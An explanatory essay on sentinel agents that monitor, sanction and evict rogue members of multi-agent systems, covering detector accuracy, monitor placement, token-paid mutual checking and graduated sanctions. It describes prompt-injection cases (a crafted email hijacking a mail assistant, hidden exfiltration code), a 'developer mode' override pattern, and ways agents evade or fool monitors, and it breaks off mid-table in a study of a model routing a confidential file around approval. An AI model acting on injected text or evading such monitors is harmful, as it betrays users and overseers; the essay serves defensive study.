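# Sentinel agents: how a society of AI agents can detect, sanction and remove rogue members without breaking itself

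## What is a sentinel agent, and what is it meant to protect?

A sentinel agent is a software agent that watches other agents in a shared system and reports, or acts on, behaviour that breaks the system's rules. The idea comes from the study of multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that deals with programs that make their own decisions in a shared environment. Examples include robots in a warehouse, trading programs in an electronic market, and assistants built on large language models that pass work to one another. A society of agents is a set of such agents, often built by different parties, that act under common rules. A rogue agent is one that breaks those rules, whether it is faulty or dishonest.

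In many designs the sentinel reports to a coordinator, the agent or body that decides how to respond. The coordinator may impose a sanction, which is a penalty or restriction for a violation, and as a last resort it may remove the offender. Removal can cause problems because other agents may depend on the removed agent. A society therefore has to preserve its desirable properties while policing itself, and those properties are easiest to see in a society where every agent obeys.

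### Traffic laws for robots

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a Stanford project that planned to fill a building with about a hundred mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could foresee every encounter, and nobody would want to reprogram all the robots whenever one joined or left. If the robots instead negotiated every encounter or appealed each time to a central controller, the number of messages could become prohibitive. To avoid these problems, Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed social laws, which are rules fixed in advance, such as keeping to the right of a path, that restrict what agents may do so that all can reach their goals.

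In Shoham and Tennenholtz's formal model, a social law is a set of pairs, each consisting of an action and a condition, and an agent may not take the action in any state where the condition holds. The law is useful if it leaves every agent a lawful plan for getting from any important state to any other, whatever the other lawful agents do. It must restrict agents enough to stop them from foiling each other's plans, but not so much that no lawful plan remains. Computing a useful law automatically is NP-complete in general, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Shoham and Tennenholtz wrote the law for their main example by hand.

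The example is a grid of n by n points with m robots on it. At each time step, a robot stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring point, and two robots on the same point have collided. Robots receive destinations at random times. The crudest law that works makes every robot follow the same fixed, snaking circuit of the whole grid. The robots need no sensors and never collide, but one may have to travel the whole grid to reach a neighbouring point, which takes about 2,300 steps on a 48 by 48 grid.

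A better law assumes that each robot can see the points immediately around it and that the robots are few for the size of the grid (m grows no faster than the square root of n). The law lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, with alternate rows running left and right and alternate columns running up and down. The first robot to reach a crossing goes first, and robots on columns win ties. A robot may turn only a small fixed number of times, k, before it leaves the streets for one of the blocks between them, each 2m points on a side. It enters the block at the lower left, drives along the bottom row, and waits for 2n + ckm ticks, where c is the time it takes to start from rest. It then crosses to the opposite corner by any shortest path and leaves along a marked exit route.

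Shoham and Tennenholtz proved three things about this law, all on the condition that every robot obeys it:

- No two robots ever collide.
- A robot can reach every point of the grid.
- For a goal that a robot alone on the grid could reach in t steps, there is a plan that reaches it in t + 2n + o(n) steps, where o(n) stands for a remainder that becomes negligible beside n as the grid grows.

The 2n in the bound comes from the compulsory wait, which gives the other robots time to finish what they are doing in the block. A trip of n steps therefore takes about 3n time steps. The rule about shortest paths prevents collisions during the crossing. Every robot crossing a block needs the same number of steps to reach the far corner, so a robot that set out earlier is always nearer to that corner than one that set out later, and the two cannot be on the same point.

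Computer scientists divide these guarantees into two kinds. "No two robots collide" is a safety property, a guarantee that something bad never happens. "Every robot can get where it is going" is a liveness property, a guarantee that something good eventually happens. Either is easy to achieve without the other. For example, a law that forbids all movement prevents collisions but also keeps robots from reaching their destinations. An observer can point to the moment a collision happens, whereas a robot that has not arrived may only be late. The time bound helps here because it sets the longest wait that lawful traffic can cause, so a robot that has waited longer can conclude that somebody has broken the law.

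The same two properties appear in the general theory, which Artikis and Pitt summarise in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*. Every state that agents can reach lawfully must be acceptable, and every acceptable goal must have a lawful plan that attains it as long as all the other agents obey. Artikis and Pitt object to the assumption that the others obey, because they study open systems, in which outsiders cannot inspect an agent's internal design, the members need not share any goal, and nobody can predict their behaviour. Some members of such a system will fail to obey, and others will choose not to. Shoham and Tennenholtz knew this, and closed their paper by asking how vulnerable the society is to rogue agents.

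### One rogue among eight

Southey tried to answer that question by simulation in *An Analysis of Social Laws in the Presence of Rogue Agents*, a University of British Columbia course paper from around 2003 or 2004. The paper was never peer reviewed, and its numbers come from a single grid configuration, so they deserve more caution than the theorems do.

Southey sorted rogues by the reason for their behaviour. Faulty agents, which the paper calls "Quixotic", do harm without intending to. Malicious agents aim to disrupt. Greedy agents have errands, as lawful agents do, but break the law to finish them sooner. Southey wrote two rogues of each class and placed them one at a time among eight lawful robots on a 48 by 48 grid for 10 million cycles.

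| Rogue | Class | Behaviour | Mean goals reached | Mean collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 63,402 | 0 |
| Chaotic | Faulty | Moves at random | 63,329 | 6,022 |
| Corpse | Faulty | Obeys, but stops at random for a time | 60,712 | 0 |
| Anarchist | Malicious | Parks on a crossing | 1 | 0 |
| Stalker | Malicious | Chases other robots to hit them | 63,292 | 12,063 |
| Cutthroat | Greedy | Takes the shortest path regardless | 63,300 | 2,004 |
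| Gentleman | Greedy | Takes the shortest path, avoiding others | 63,377 | 0 |

The "means" cannot be averages over all nine robots. The Gentleman reached 313,870 goals, and an average that included it would be above 91,000. The figures evidently describe the typical lawful robot, which is more useful to know.

A robot that breaks down half the time reduces the number of goals the others reach by about 4 per cent. A robot that parks on a crossing can stop them all. Within 300 ticks, all eight had tried to pass through and were stuck, because the law tells a robot to wait when the point ahead is occupied and does not let it go round by driving the wrong way up a street. There were no collisions in the whole run, so safety held while liveness collapsed. The Stalker caused thousands of collisions but barely reduced the number of goals reached, partly because colliding robots in the simulation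 share a square for a moment and drive on unharmed, unlike real machines.

The Gentleman breaks the law without leaving the other robots measurably worse off. Before each move it looks two squares in every direction, works out which squares the lawful robots could enter next, and avoids them. It can do this because the law makes the others so predictable. It reached nearly five times as many goals as they did, and Southey found no collisions even in runs of a billion cycles. A watcher that looked only for damage would never notice this robot, yet its success gives every other programmer a reason to cheat. If they all did, the predictability its method depends on would be gone. The Cutthroat, which takes no such care, reached 318,122 goals, barely more than the Gentleman, so in this setting a cheat loses almost nothing by being careful.

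### Bending the law, building it in, or policing it

One way to cope with rogues is to relax the law. Briggs and Cook proposed in the 1990s that each rule should carry a rank, so that an agent with no lawful move could drop the least important rule and try again. Southey doubted that this would help much on the grid, where the law often requires robots to stand still, and suggested a more cautious version. A robot that has waited longer than lawful traffic could require may leave its route, steer around the obstacle using the Gentleman's look-ahead, and rejoin the route further on. This should deal with a Corpse or an Anarchist, but it does little about a Stalker, which moves. Most of the proofs also no longer hold, because robots that leave their routes are not where the law requires them to be. Southey did not simulate any of these remedies.

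A different approach is to make violations impossible. In *Regulated MAS* (multi-agent systems), Noriega, Chopra and colleagues use Jones and Sergot's distinction between regimentation and regulation. Regimentation makes an agent unable to break a rule, while regulation leaves it able to do so but tries to influence its choice, usually by attaching consequences. In their example, a bank's software can ensure that an account is never overdrawn, because the account exists only inside that software. But it cannot stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, because the customer, the pen and the cheque are all outside the software. Similarly, no marketplace can physically prevent a seller from taking the money and failing to ship the goods.

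Regimentation is hard to improve on where it is available, because it leaves no violations to detect or punish, but its reach is limited. On the grid, every programmer would have to install a drive controller that blocks unlawful moves. Even then, it would not help against a Corpse, because the controller cannot make a dead motor turn. Duties to act are generally harder to build in than prohibitions, and much of liveness consists of such duties.

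The remaining approach is enforcement, in which somebody watches for violations and acts on them. Southey considered a central authority that could take away a rogue's goals or send lawful robots to block its path. An authority too weak to punish could still mark the rogue, so that the others can avoid it and need not treat every stranger as dangerous. Southey also objected that a single authority often cannot examine every move of every agent. Noriega and colleagues therefore leave open who enforces the rules, allowing for a central mechanism, specialised enforcement agents, or members who control one another.

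In practice, enforcement can also rely on regimentation. A society cannot regiment what goes on inside an agent that somebody else built, but it can often regiment access to its own message channels and records. It usually expels a software agent by cutting off that access.

### From fault handling to policing

Hägg proposed the first sentinels in 1996 to handle faults, not crime. Each sentinel looked after one function of the system, monitoring the messages among the agents that jointly provided it and stepping in when one of them failed. The working agents therefore did not have to carry the repair code, but the sentinel was a new weak point because it could become a bottleneck or fail itself.

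Klein and Dellarocas (1999) turned the idea into a general service, which they compared to a "coordination doctor" that knows how agent systems fail and looks for symptoms. *A Proposed Approach for Handling Exceptions in Multi-Agent Systems* describes how it works. A new agent registers a rough model of its normal behaviour. The service looks up how that kind of behaviour can go wrong and creates a sentinel for each possible failure, such as a task running late or a ring of agents all waiting for one another. When a sentinel detects its pattern, a diagnosis agent ranks the possible causes and a resolution agent carries out a repair from a stock of about 300 strategies. Agents have to cooperate to some degree, by answering questions about their own state and accepting changes to their tasks.

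This is close to policing, because a fault and a refusal can look identical from outside. Potiron, Taillibert and El Fallah Seghrouchni studied the case of an agent that waits for a reply that never comes. The waiting agent cannot tell whether the message was lost, the other machine crashed, or the other agent, being autonomous, decided not to answer. Klein and Dellarocas (2000) explicitly included dishonesty among the problems to handle. Their paper, *Domain-Independent Exception Handling Services That Increase Robustness in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, describes an agent that claims every skill, underbids everybody, wins most of the contracts and delivers nothing. They would catch it by keeping a record of each agent's performance over time.

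More recent sentinels watch the messages that language-model agents send each other. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2026) considers agents from different vendors that talk in a shared conversation, where one bad message can influence every agent that reads it. The message may contain an invented fact or a prompt injection, which is text written so that a model will treat it as an instruction. An agent that was never attacked itself may then repeat it. A sentinel can see that a robot is on the wrong side of the street, but it has to judge what a message means, and the best detector in the paper's tests wrongly flagged about one in nine harmless messages. The paper's sentinels can flag or block messages, but the coordinator punishes agents by revoking their access or isolating them.

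Companies sell much of this as "guardian agents", a term that IT Brew credits to the advisory firm Gartner. Gartner (2025) divides them into reviewers, which check what an AI system has produced; monitors, which track what agents do for follow-up; and protectors, which adjust or block actions and permissions while the system runs. Monitors and protectors are sentinel agents in the sense used here, but a reviewer may only check documents for accuracy, without watching a society of agents. Gartner predicted that guardian agents would take 10 to 15 per cent of the market for AI agents by 2030. Gartner sells advice on the subject, and its forecast started from a low base. In its May 2025 poll of 147 technology managers, 24 per cent had deployed a few AI agents and only 4 per cent had deployed more than a dozen. In 2026 IT Brew reported that Gartner estimated companies were spending less than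 1 per cent of their agent budgets on guardian agents, and that it advised independent monitoring of the guardians themselves.

### Taking an agent out

A coordinator can deal with a rogue agent in three ways, which people often confuse. Quarantine reversibly restricts the agent's access or communication. Eviction removes the agent from the society, whether or not its program keeps running. Termination stops the program.

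The Anarchist on its crossing shows why the differences matter. If the coordinator quarantines it, so that no other robot listens to its messages, or evicts it by striking it off the list of members, it still blocks the crossing. If somebody terminates it by cutting the power, it stays where it is, and the eight robots queuing behind it are still stuck. Somebody has to tow it away. The traffic law then works as before, because Shoham and Tennenholtz designed the law for a population that changes and gave no robot a special role.

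Losing one agent can disrupt most software societies, because their members depend on one another's work. A departed agent may leave behind a file that only it could unlock, or a task that others still believe it is doing. Klein and Dellarocas describe a subcontractor that dies in the middle of a job. The agent that hired it waits for results that will not come. Agents to which the subcontractor had passed work stay busy with it, although nobody needs it any longer, and the directory that matches jobs to agents keeps recommending the dead agent. To recover, the system has to clear the directory entry, put the failed jobs out to bid again and cancel the orphaned work.

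This leads to the eviction constraint, the requirement that whatever the society promised its members before removing a violator must still hold during and after the removal. Robots must not collide while the tow truck is on the grid, and the violator's jobs must still get done. This requirement is easy to overlook. Killing a fraudulent subcontractor is an agent death, and it leaves the same unfinished jobs and stale directory entry as a crash. Yet Klein and Dellarocas treat fraud and agent death as separate problems with separate remedies, and for fraud they recommend that the system "kill", "exile" or simply "ignore" the agent.

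## How does a sentinel detect a rogue agent?

A coordinator can act only on detected violations. Which violations a sentinel detects depends on which messages it receives and how it distinguishes bad messages from harmless ones.

### Where the sentinel stands

Gosmar and Dahl adapt their placements from established patterns in software architecture. A sidecar is a sentinel that runs alongside a single agent on the same machine, and starts and stops with it. It intercepts each message to or from the agent, so it can block the message or strip out personal data. Sharing a machine also lets the two programs exchange data quickly. However, the society needs one sidecar per agent, and each sees only its own agent's traffic. The sidecar also has to run where the agent runs, which is a problem if the society suspects the agent's owner.

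A gateway, or proxy, is an intermediary through which every message must pass. It monitors the whole conversation, can block any part of it and keeps a single log. It also delays every message, and if it fails or becomes overloaded, the conversation stops. Operators can run several gateways behind a load balancer, but this makes the system more complicated.

A listener subscribes to the shared channel and reads the messages on it. It does not delay messages, but it cannot block them either, and other agents may act on a message before the listener raises an alarm. Like a gateway, it can compare the conduct of different agents, so in principle it could detect several of them working together even if each one's messages look innocent.

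Designers can also mix these positions, for example by running quick checks in a gateway and slow ones in a listener. This is attractive because the most effective detectors are slow.

### Judging the messages

The detector that needs the least computation is a fixed rule, such as a pattern of forbidden text. Gosmar and Dahl's prototype listener has four of these patterns. One matches attempts to switch a model into a "developer mode", and another matches requests for sensitive files. Checking a message against the patterns takes well under a millisecond, but an attacker who knows them can word a message to avoid them.

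A behavioural check compares a sender's conduct with a baseline, regardless of what its messages say. The prototype flags any sender that posts more than eight messages in ten seconds. It also looks for repeated probing and messages of abnormal length within a conversation. The check abstains when an agent has no history to compare.

The third detector is a language model that reads each message in context and returns a risk score between 0 and 1 for each of five kinds of attack: prompt injection, data exfiltration (sending private data out), hallucination (inventing facts), misuse of tools, and posing as another agent. The sentinel flags the message if the score for prompt injection reaches 0.70 or any other score reaches 0.50.

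In the 2025 version of their paper, Gosmar and Dahl injected 162 attacks into a simulated travel-planning conversation and reported that the sentinel detected all of them. That result is weak evidence of the sentinel's accuracy because the test did not measure false alarms, and a sentinel that flagged every message would also have scored 100 per cent. Gosmar and Dahl acknowledged this, and their 2026 version uses 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages. They deliberately made the harmless messages difficult to classify by including authorised data exports, discussions of security flaws and quotations of attacks.

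The table gives each detector's recall (the share of attacks it caught) and false-positive rate (the share of harmless messages it flagged). Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B are language models small enough to run on a laptop.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Recall | Harmless messages flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 130 | 0.260 | 50 | 0.100 |
| Behavioural check | 28 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.000 |
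| Gemma 4 12B | 419 | 0.838 | 57 | 0.114 |
| Qwen3 8B | 217 | 0.434 | 11 | 0.022 |
| Rules, behaviour and Gemma 4 | 419 | 0.838 | 84 | 0.168 |
| Rules, behaviour and Qwen3 | 276 | 0.552 | 58 | 0.116 |

The rules caught 130 of the 180 attacks graded easy and none of the other 320. All 50 of their false alarms were legitimate messages that contained a forbidden phrase. The test was somewhat biased against the rules, because the difficulty grades largely reflected whether an attack matched the rules' patterns, and the harmless half of the test was designed to contain forbidden phrases. The rules would probably do better on ordinary traffic.

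Gemma 4 caught every easy attack and 93 of the 135 hard ones. It found all 100 attempts at data exfiltration but only 68 of the 100 hallucinations, which it had to judge from its own knowledge alone. It was also poor at telling types of attack apart. It caught 44 of the 50 impersonation attempts but put only 8 of them in the right category. A coordinator that chose between revoking credentials and quarantining the sender based on its labels would often choose the wrong response.

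Qwen3's recall was low mainly because it gave lower risk scores, which left many attacks it had partly recognised below the thresholds. Gosmar and Dahl chose new thresholds using half of the messages and tested them on the other half. In that second half, Qwen3 caught 184 of the 267 attacks with the new thresholds, up from 106, and flagged 10 of the 244 harmless messages, up from 4. An operator who changes the model inside a sentinel therefore has to set the thresholds again.

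Adding detectors does not always help. When any one detector could flag a message, adding the rules to Gemma 4 caught no more attacks and raised 27 more false alarms. Adding the rules and the behavioural check to Qwen3 caught 59 more attacks but raised 47 more false alarms. A better arrangement let the two most specific rules flag messages without calling the model, and left every other message to the model. With Gemma 4, this gave the same results as the model alone, with 89 fewer model calls out of 1,000.

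Gemma 4 took about 9.5 seconds per message on a laptop, which is too slow for a gateway in a live conversation. Even a listener on that machine, reading one message at a time, would fall behind if the society posted more than about six messages a minute. Faster hardware would shorten the delay, but Gosmar and Dahl did not test any.

Almost every conversation in this test consisted of a single message, so the behavioural check had little to analyse. Gosmar and Dahl therefore tried it on 100 longer conversations, half of them hostile. It caught 40 of the 50 hostile ones, including every burst of messages and every case of repeated probing. It also flagged 25 of the 50 honest ones, exactly the ones in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. The check does not look at content, so it cannot tell persistence from probing. Gosmar and Dahl conclude that its output should inform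 the language model or the coordinator, not count as a verdict.

Half the messages in the main test were attacks, but a working society should see a much smaller share. If one message in a thousand were an attack, Gemma 4 at these error rates would raise about 136 false alarms for every attack it caught, and Qwen3 about 50. The true figures should be lower, because ordinary messages are easier to classify than the test's harmless messages. They would have to be far lower before a single alarm could justify evicting an agent.

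One of the main reasons to have a sentinel watch the whole society is that it could catch agents that collude, but Gosmar and Dahl did not test this.

### Following who talks to whom

Some attacks consist of steps that each look harmless, so a sentinel can catch them only by connecting the steps. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a graph whose nodes are agents and tools and whose edges are messages and tool calls. The sentinel maps the permitted connections from the system's configuration, then records the ones that agents use. It checks whether each node keeps to its role, whether any edge carries a malicious instruction, and whether a whole path matches one in a library of known attack routes. A language model drafts the library and security experts correct it.

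One of the two case studies is an email assistant. A classifier agent reads incoming mail and passes it either to a summariser, which prepares a notice for the user, or to a responder, which writes a reply for a tool to send. In the attack, a crafted email tricks the classifier into choosing the responder. The responder then sends the attacker's text in the user's name. A routine automatic reply takes the same path, so the path alone doesn't reveal the attack. The sentinel had to find the instructions hidden in the email and the unauthorised address in the call to the sending tool. When a path looks suspicious but the first checks find nothing, the sentinel repeats them with a stricter threshold. If it still finds nothing, it refers the case to a person.

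The sentinel also caught an attack on Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose agent system, in which a request for a summary hid code that sent data out. Neither study by He and colleagues gives a false-positive rate, so the evidence resembles Gosmar and Dahl's 2025 test more than the later test. The method also detects collusion, according to He and colleagues, but both attacks came from outside, through an email and a user's request.

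A library of attack routes contains only attacks that somebody has thought of. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, instead train a detector on normal conversations alone. Their program turns each agent's answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It joins this vector to an average over the agent's neighbours and an average over the whole system, and a small neural network condenses the three into one vector, z. To give the network something to reject, the program adds random noise to the vectors of a few agents and treats these as rogues. Training pulls the normal agents' vectors together and pushes the corrupted ones away. In use, the suspicion score of agent i among N agents is

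s(i) = −(1/N) × Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The less an agent resembles the others, the higher its score. The system then cuts the links of the highest scorers.

Miao and colleagues report the detector's AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen rogue scores higher than a randomly chosen honest agent. Random guessing would give 50 per cent. BlindGuard scored between 60 and 94 per cent, depending on the attack and the layout of the network, while G-Safeguard, a detector trained on labelled attacks, scored between 94 and 100. But G-Safeguard did worse than BlindGuard on an attack it had not seen in training. After training on prompt injection, it scored only 60 to 64 per cent against agents with poisoned memories, compared with 73 to 79 for BlindGuard. A society should therefore train its detector on labelled attacks when it knows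 which ones to expect, but BlindGuard may do better against unfamiliar attacks.

The test results call for caution because every test had exactly three rogues, and the detector always flagged the three most suspicious agents. In a society with no rogues, the same procedure would accuse three honest members. The score also measures only how unusual an agent is, so an honest agent would stand out if it alone had the right answer or if most of the agents were rogues.

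### Members who watch one another

Specialised sentinels may be too expensive to run in a large society. The members could monitor each other instead, but checking takes effort and benefits everybody, so each member would prefer to leave it to the others. In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016) designed a way to pay members for monitoring.

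One example is a website on which agents post content and some posts break the rules. Fines could fund the checking, but an agent can dodge a fine by leaving and rejoining under a new name, so the scheme uses tokens instead. An agent pays one token to post. Members who are short of tokens volunteer to check the post before it appears, and the system picks one of them at random. If the checker finds a violation, the post is discarded and the checker earns 1/b tokens, where b is the share of posts that are bad. Otherwise the checker earns nothing. If one post in five is bad, finding a violation earns five tokens, so a check earns one token on average, enough for one post. Newcomers start without tokens, so an agent can't get free posts by rejoining under a new name.

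The total number of tokens has to stay constant, because with too many, hardly any agents would need to earn more by checking, and with too few, agents could not afford to post. Tokens therefore move only between members. The poster's token goes to a randomly chosen member, and another randomly chosen member with enough tokens pays the finder.

Alechina and colleagues proved that members can monitor each other perfectly when violations are accidental. If the society is large and its members are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which members check every post and catch every bad one, and no member can gain more than a negligible amount by behaving differently. In another equilibrium, nobody checks anything, so the designers have to announce the first equilibrium and ask members to follow it.

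Perfect enforcement is impossible when agents break the rules on purpose. If checkers caught every bad post, nobody would submit one, so checkers would find nothing and earn nothing. They would then stop looking and merely claim to have looked, which would make bad posts profitable again.

The society can still make violations as rare as it likes. Suppose a good post is worth 1 to its author and an undetected bad post is worth κ, which is greater than 1. After each post arrives, the society has it checked with probability 1 − 1/κ. A bad post then gets through with probability 1/κ, so it earns 1 on average, the same as a good post. Since agents now have no reason to prefer either, the society can steer them towards a small target share of bad posts, β*, by checking more often when the share rises above the target and less often when it falls below. If a bad post is worth twice as much as a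 good one and the target is 1 per cent, the society checks half of all posts and pays 100 tokens for each violation found. It needs that 1 per cent of violations to continue, because without them nobody would have a reason to keep checking.

In simulations with 1,000 agents, the distribution of tokens settled quickly and stayed stable. But the simulated agents followed the prescribed strategy, so these runs tested the token supply, not whether real agents would cooperate. All members keep the accounts and the system stops if they disagree, so one malicious agent can halt it by lying about a balance. To prevent this, Alechina and colleagues suggest protocols that let members reach agreement even when some of them lie.

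Burgess (2026), in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, makes a different case for mutual watching. He uses promise theory, which treats every agent as autonomous and able to make promises only about its own behaviour. On this view, orders from an outside police force are generally ineffective because agents may be unable or unwilling to comply. Members who police together by reporting on one another could stop deviations before they become dangerous. Burgess warns, however, that a central body coordinating the reports could capture the system, and that reporting may turn into bullying where members already regard the police as an enemy.

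Burgess offers an argument but no experiment, and he thinks mutual reporting needs high trust, which is scarce among agents built by strangers. Alechina and colleagues' approach needs less trust because a checker must produce evidence that anybody can verify almost instantly. Producing such evidence is realistic for a copyrighted image but much harder for a message that may or may not be a prompt injection.

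### What a monitor cannot see

Burgess's theory also holds that no agent can observe the inside of another. A sentinel therefore has to infer everything from messages and actions, and it often doesn't see all of those. Suppose a society forbids its members to pass customer data to outsiders, but its sentinel sees only the shared channel and the log of who opened which file. The sentinel cannot enforce the rule as written. It could enforce a narrower rule against posting customer data in the channel, which would accuse no innocent agent but miss every leak by another route. It could also enforce a broader rule that forbids agents with outside connections to open the customer file, which would stop more leaks but also some honest work. The designers have to choose which error they prefer, and they should state the rule the sentinel can check, so that members know what will count as a violation.

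A monitor may also see a violation and fail to recognise it. Alechina and colleagues assume that a check always finds a violation if there is one, but remark that their approach extends easily to checks that sometimes fail. In their payoffs, an honest post is worth 1 and a bad post that isn't caught is worth κ. If the society checks a share c of all posts and each check catches a bad post with probability ρ, a bad post earns κ(1 − cρ) on average. Cheating stops being worthwhile only when this average is no more than 1, so even a society that checks every post can deter cheating only if κ is at most 1/(1 − ρ). With Gemma 4's recall of 0.838, and ignoring false alarms, the limit is about 6. Above that limit, an agent that loses only the blocked post when caught will do better by continuing to cheat.

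## Which sanctions come before eviction, and when do they deter?

If an agent gains by trying again after it is blocked, the coordinator has to impose a penalty beyond the block to deter it. Eviction is the most severe penalty available, but designers usually put milder sanctions before it because evicting an agent can harm the rest of the society.

### The ladder

| Sanction | What the coordinator does | Main purpose |
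|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notifies the agent or its operator of a violation | Information |
| Blocked action | Stops one action and lets the agent carry on | Containment |
| Lost reputation | Lowers a score that others consult | Information for others, deterrence |
| Lost deposit | Keeps money or tokens that the agent put down on joining | Deterrence |
| Rate limit | Caps how often the agent may act | Containment |
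| Suspended privileges | Withdraws some rights for a time, such as voting or using a tool | Containment, deterrence |
| Quarantine | Cuts the agent's access or communication until somebody has examined it | Containment, repair |
| Eviction | Ends the agent's membership | Containment, deterrence |

Few systems use every step. In the workshop volume *Coordination, Organization, Institutions and Norms in Agent Systems* (edited by Cranefield and Noriega, 2011), Balke and Villatoro add compensation, retaliation and setting an example to the usual aims of a sanction. They also distinguish direct sanctions, such as fines and bans, from indirect ones, such as warnings and loss of reputation, which affect only the agent's future dealings. If reputation spreads by rumour, every member judges and punishes, and nobody can control the size of the penalty or reverse it.

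A central score is easier to control. Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes one for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. An agent's reputation is

r = α / (α + β),

where α and β both start at 1. Each good outcome, such as an accepted contribution, raises α, and each bad one, such as a rejected contribution or a sanction, raises β. If each outcome counts as 1, a single sanction takes a newcomer from 0.50 to 0.33, but it takes an agent with 98 good outcomes only from 0.99 to 0.98. An established agent can therefore afford an occasional violation. A deposit doesn't have this weakness, which is one reason why Ethereum, a blockchain network, requires deposits from the members that validate its transactions.

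Somebody also has to apply the sanction. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a programming language in which designers can write rules for this. In its example, an agent named Alice has three seconds to reach a goal. If Alice fails and is not in an emergency, the program creates a fine, which a second agent, Bob, has two seconds to apply. If Bob fails, the program orders Bob's removal. Neither rule passes Bob's job to another agent, so removing Bob may leave the fine uncollected.

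### Agents built to punish

In *On Partially Controlled Multi-Agent Systems* (1996), Brafman and Tennenholtz asked how a designer who controls only some of the agents could make the others obey. Their example is a warehouse where robots have to return every tool to its place. A new designer, under pressure to deliver better performance, builds a robot that saves time by leaving the tools wherever it used them. The first designer can't reprogram that robot, but can build some of the obedient robots to punish it.

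Brafman and Tennenholtz model the problem as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does. Two agents meet at random, and each obeys or cheats. The table gives the first agent's payoff.

| | The other obeys | The other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys | 2 | −10 |
| The agent cheats | 10 | −5 |

A punishing agent obeys until it learns that another agent has cheated, and from then on it uses the cheating move against the offender. Obeying earns 2. A cheat earns 8 more than that when it meets an ordinary obedient agent and 7 less when it meets a punisher. Since a cheat is equally likely to meet any other agent, cheating becomes worse than obeying when there are more than 8 punishers for every 7 ordinary obedient agents.

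Suppose one cheat meets each of 100 other agents once. If 54 of them are punishers, the cheat gets 46 × 10 − 54 × 5 = 190, or 1.9 per meeting, slightly less than the 2 it would get by obeying. If only 53 are punishers, it gets 2.05 per meeting, and cheating is the better choice. More than half of the other agents must therefore be punishers to deter cheating, and each punisher needs extra code to detect violations and change its behaviour.

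A harsher punishment would reduce that number. If the cheat lost 100 instead of 5 in each meeting with a punisher, eight punishers would be enough. But the game limits how much harm a punisher can do. Brafman and Tennenholtz prove that the harshest available punishment is the strategy the punisher would choose if its only aim were to lower the other agent's payoff. In this game, that strategy is to cheat.

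The designer can also choose a law that is less tempting to break. Brafman and Tennenholtz consider a version of the game in which two agents that cooperate earn 0 each. One law requires both agents to cooperate, and another lets the agent in the first role take 10 from the agent in the second. Because roles are assigned at random, both laws give an average of 0. An agent that breaks the first law gains 10, while an agent that breaks the second only reduces its loss from 10 to 5. By Brafman and Tennenholtz's condition, punishers must make up more than two thirds of the other agents to enforce the first law, but just over one third to enforce the second.

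If the threat works, nobody cheats and the punishers never have to act. But this conclusion rests on several assumptions:

- The agents, or the designers who build them, maximise their expected payoff.
- The punishers see every game or learn its result.
- Everybody knows about the punishment, and nobody can switch it off.
- No agent breaks the law because of a fault.

The figure of 54 is also a long-run average, because it counts only meetings after the punishers have identified the cheat. An agent that exploits each of them once and then leaves is never punished. Imperfect detection raises the number of punishers needed, to 64 if they recognise the cheat in only 84 per cent of their meetings.

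A threat also can't deter an agent that doesn't know about it and learns only from its own payoffs. Brafman and Tennenholtz show that a teacher can't get such an agent to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by punishing it constantly, because the agent gets a higher payoff by cheating whichever move the teacher repeats. The teacher therefore has to vary its response.

### Agents that a threat cannot reach

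Southey placed three kinds of rogue agent on the grid, and only the greedy ones fit Brafman and Tennenholtz's assumptions. A robot with a dead motor can't obey even to avoid a fine, and a malicious agent may accept the fine in order to do damage.

Many agents built on language models also retain nothing between interactions, Johnson points out, so an agent punished in one round may have no record of the punishment in the next. A ban may not deter such an agent either, since it has no social standing to lose and may be able to return under a new identity. Johnson therefore requires the system itself to enforce sanctions by restricting the agent's access.

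The protocol's sanctions escalate from warnings to rate limits, suspended privileges and finally a ban. They escalate faster for serious violations, such as coordinated manipulation, than for poor contributions. Agents that remember earlier penalties may change their behaviour to avoid the next one. Sanctions only limit the damage done by agents that don't remember them. A rate limit, for example, slows down an agent that can otherwise produce bad contributions with almost no effort.

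The operator of a forgetful agent remembers sanctions and can be deterred by them. Brafman and Tennenholtz similarly noted that their argument doesn't require intelligent robots, only designers who want to get the most out of them. Johnson's protocol notifies operators at the higher steps so they can pause and repair the agent, and it publishes each agent's standing, which they can check at any time. These measures can deter an operator only if the operator would be worse off when the agent loses access.

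Johnson treats broken agents differently from attackers. Random errors suggest a fault, while errors that consistently favour bad content suggest an attack. An agent that seems broken goes into quarantine, where its votes count for less and its contributions wait in a low-priority queue, but it doesn't move up the ladder of sanctions. An attacker could make random errors to get this gentler treatment, so the protocol limits the advantage with a deadline, after which an unrepaired agent faces the ordinary sanctions.

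Johnson simulated the protocol with 100 agents but did not test the graduated sanctions, so the simulation gives no evidence that they deter bad agents. It did test reputation, by giving agents with better records more weight in votes. This raised precision, the share of accepted contributions that were good, by 3.2 percentage points under moderately hostile conditions and by 6.9 points under severe ones. The simulation therefore gives some evidence that reputation can contain bad agents.

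### Blocking an action without punishing the agent

The POLIS research programme tested blocking without a further penalty. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, Abdullah X (2026) gave a language model an organisation's confidential file and a task that required a specialist. The model could pass the file to a specialist inside or outside the organisation, but it needed approval to send it outside. Using the outside specialist was always worth 10 points and getting approval led to 9, while the value of the immediate internal option fell from 10 to 2 across the scenarios. Each episode allowed up to six actions, and the model could choose again after a block.

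The table shows four of the six arrangements, each of which Abdullah X tested in 384 episodes with four inexpensive models.

| Arrangement | Episodes with a blocked attempt | Episodes with a violation | Episodes completed lawfully |
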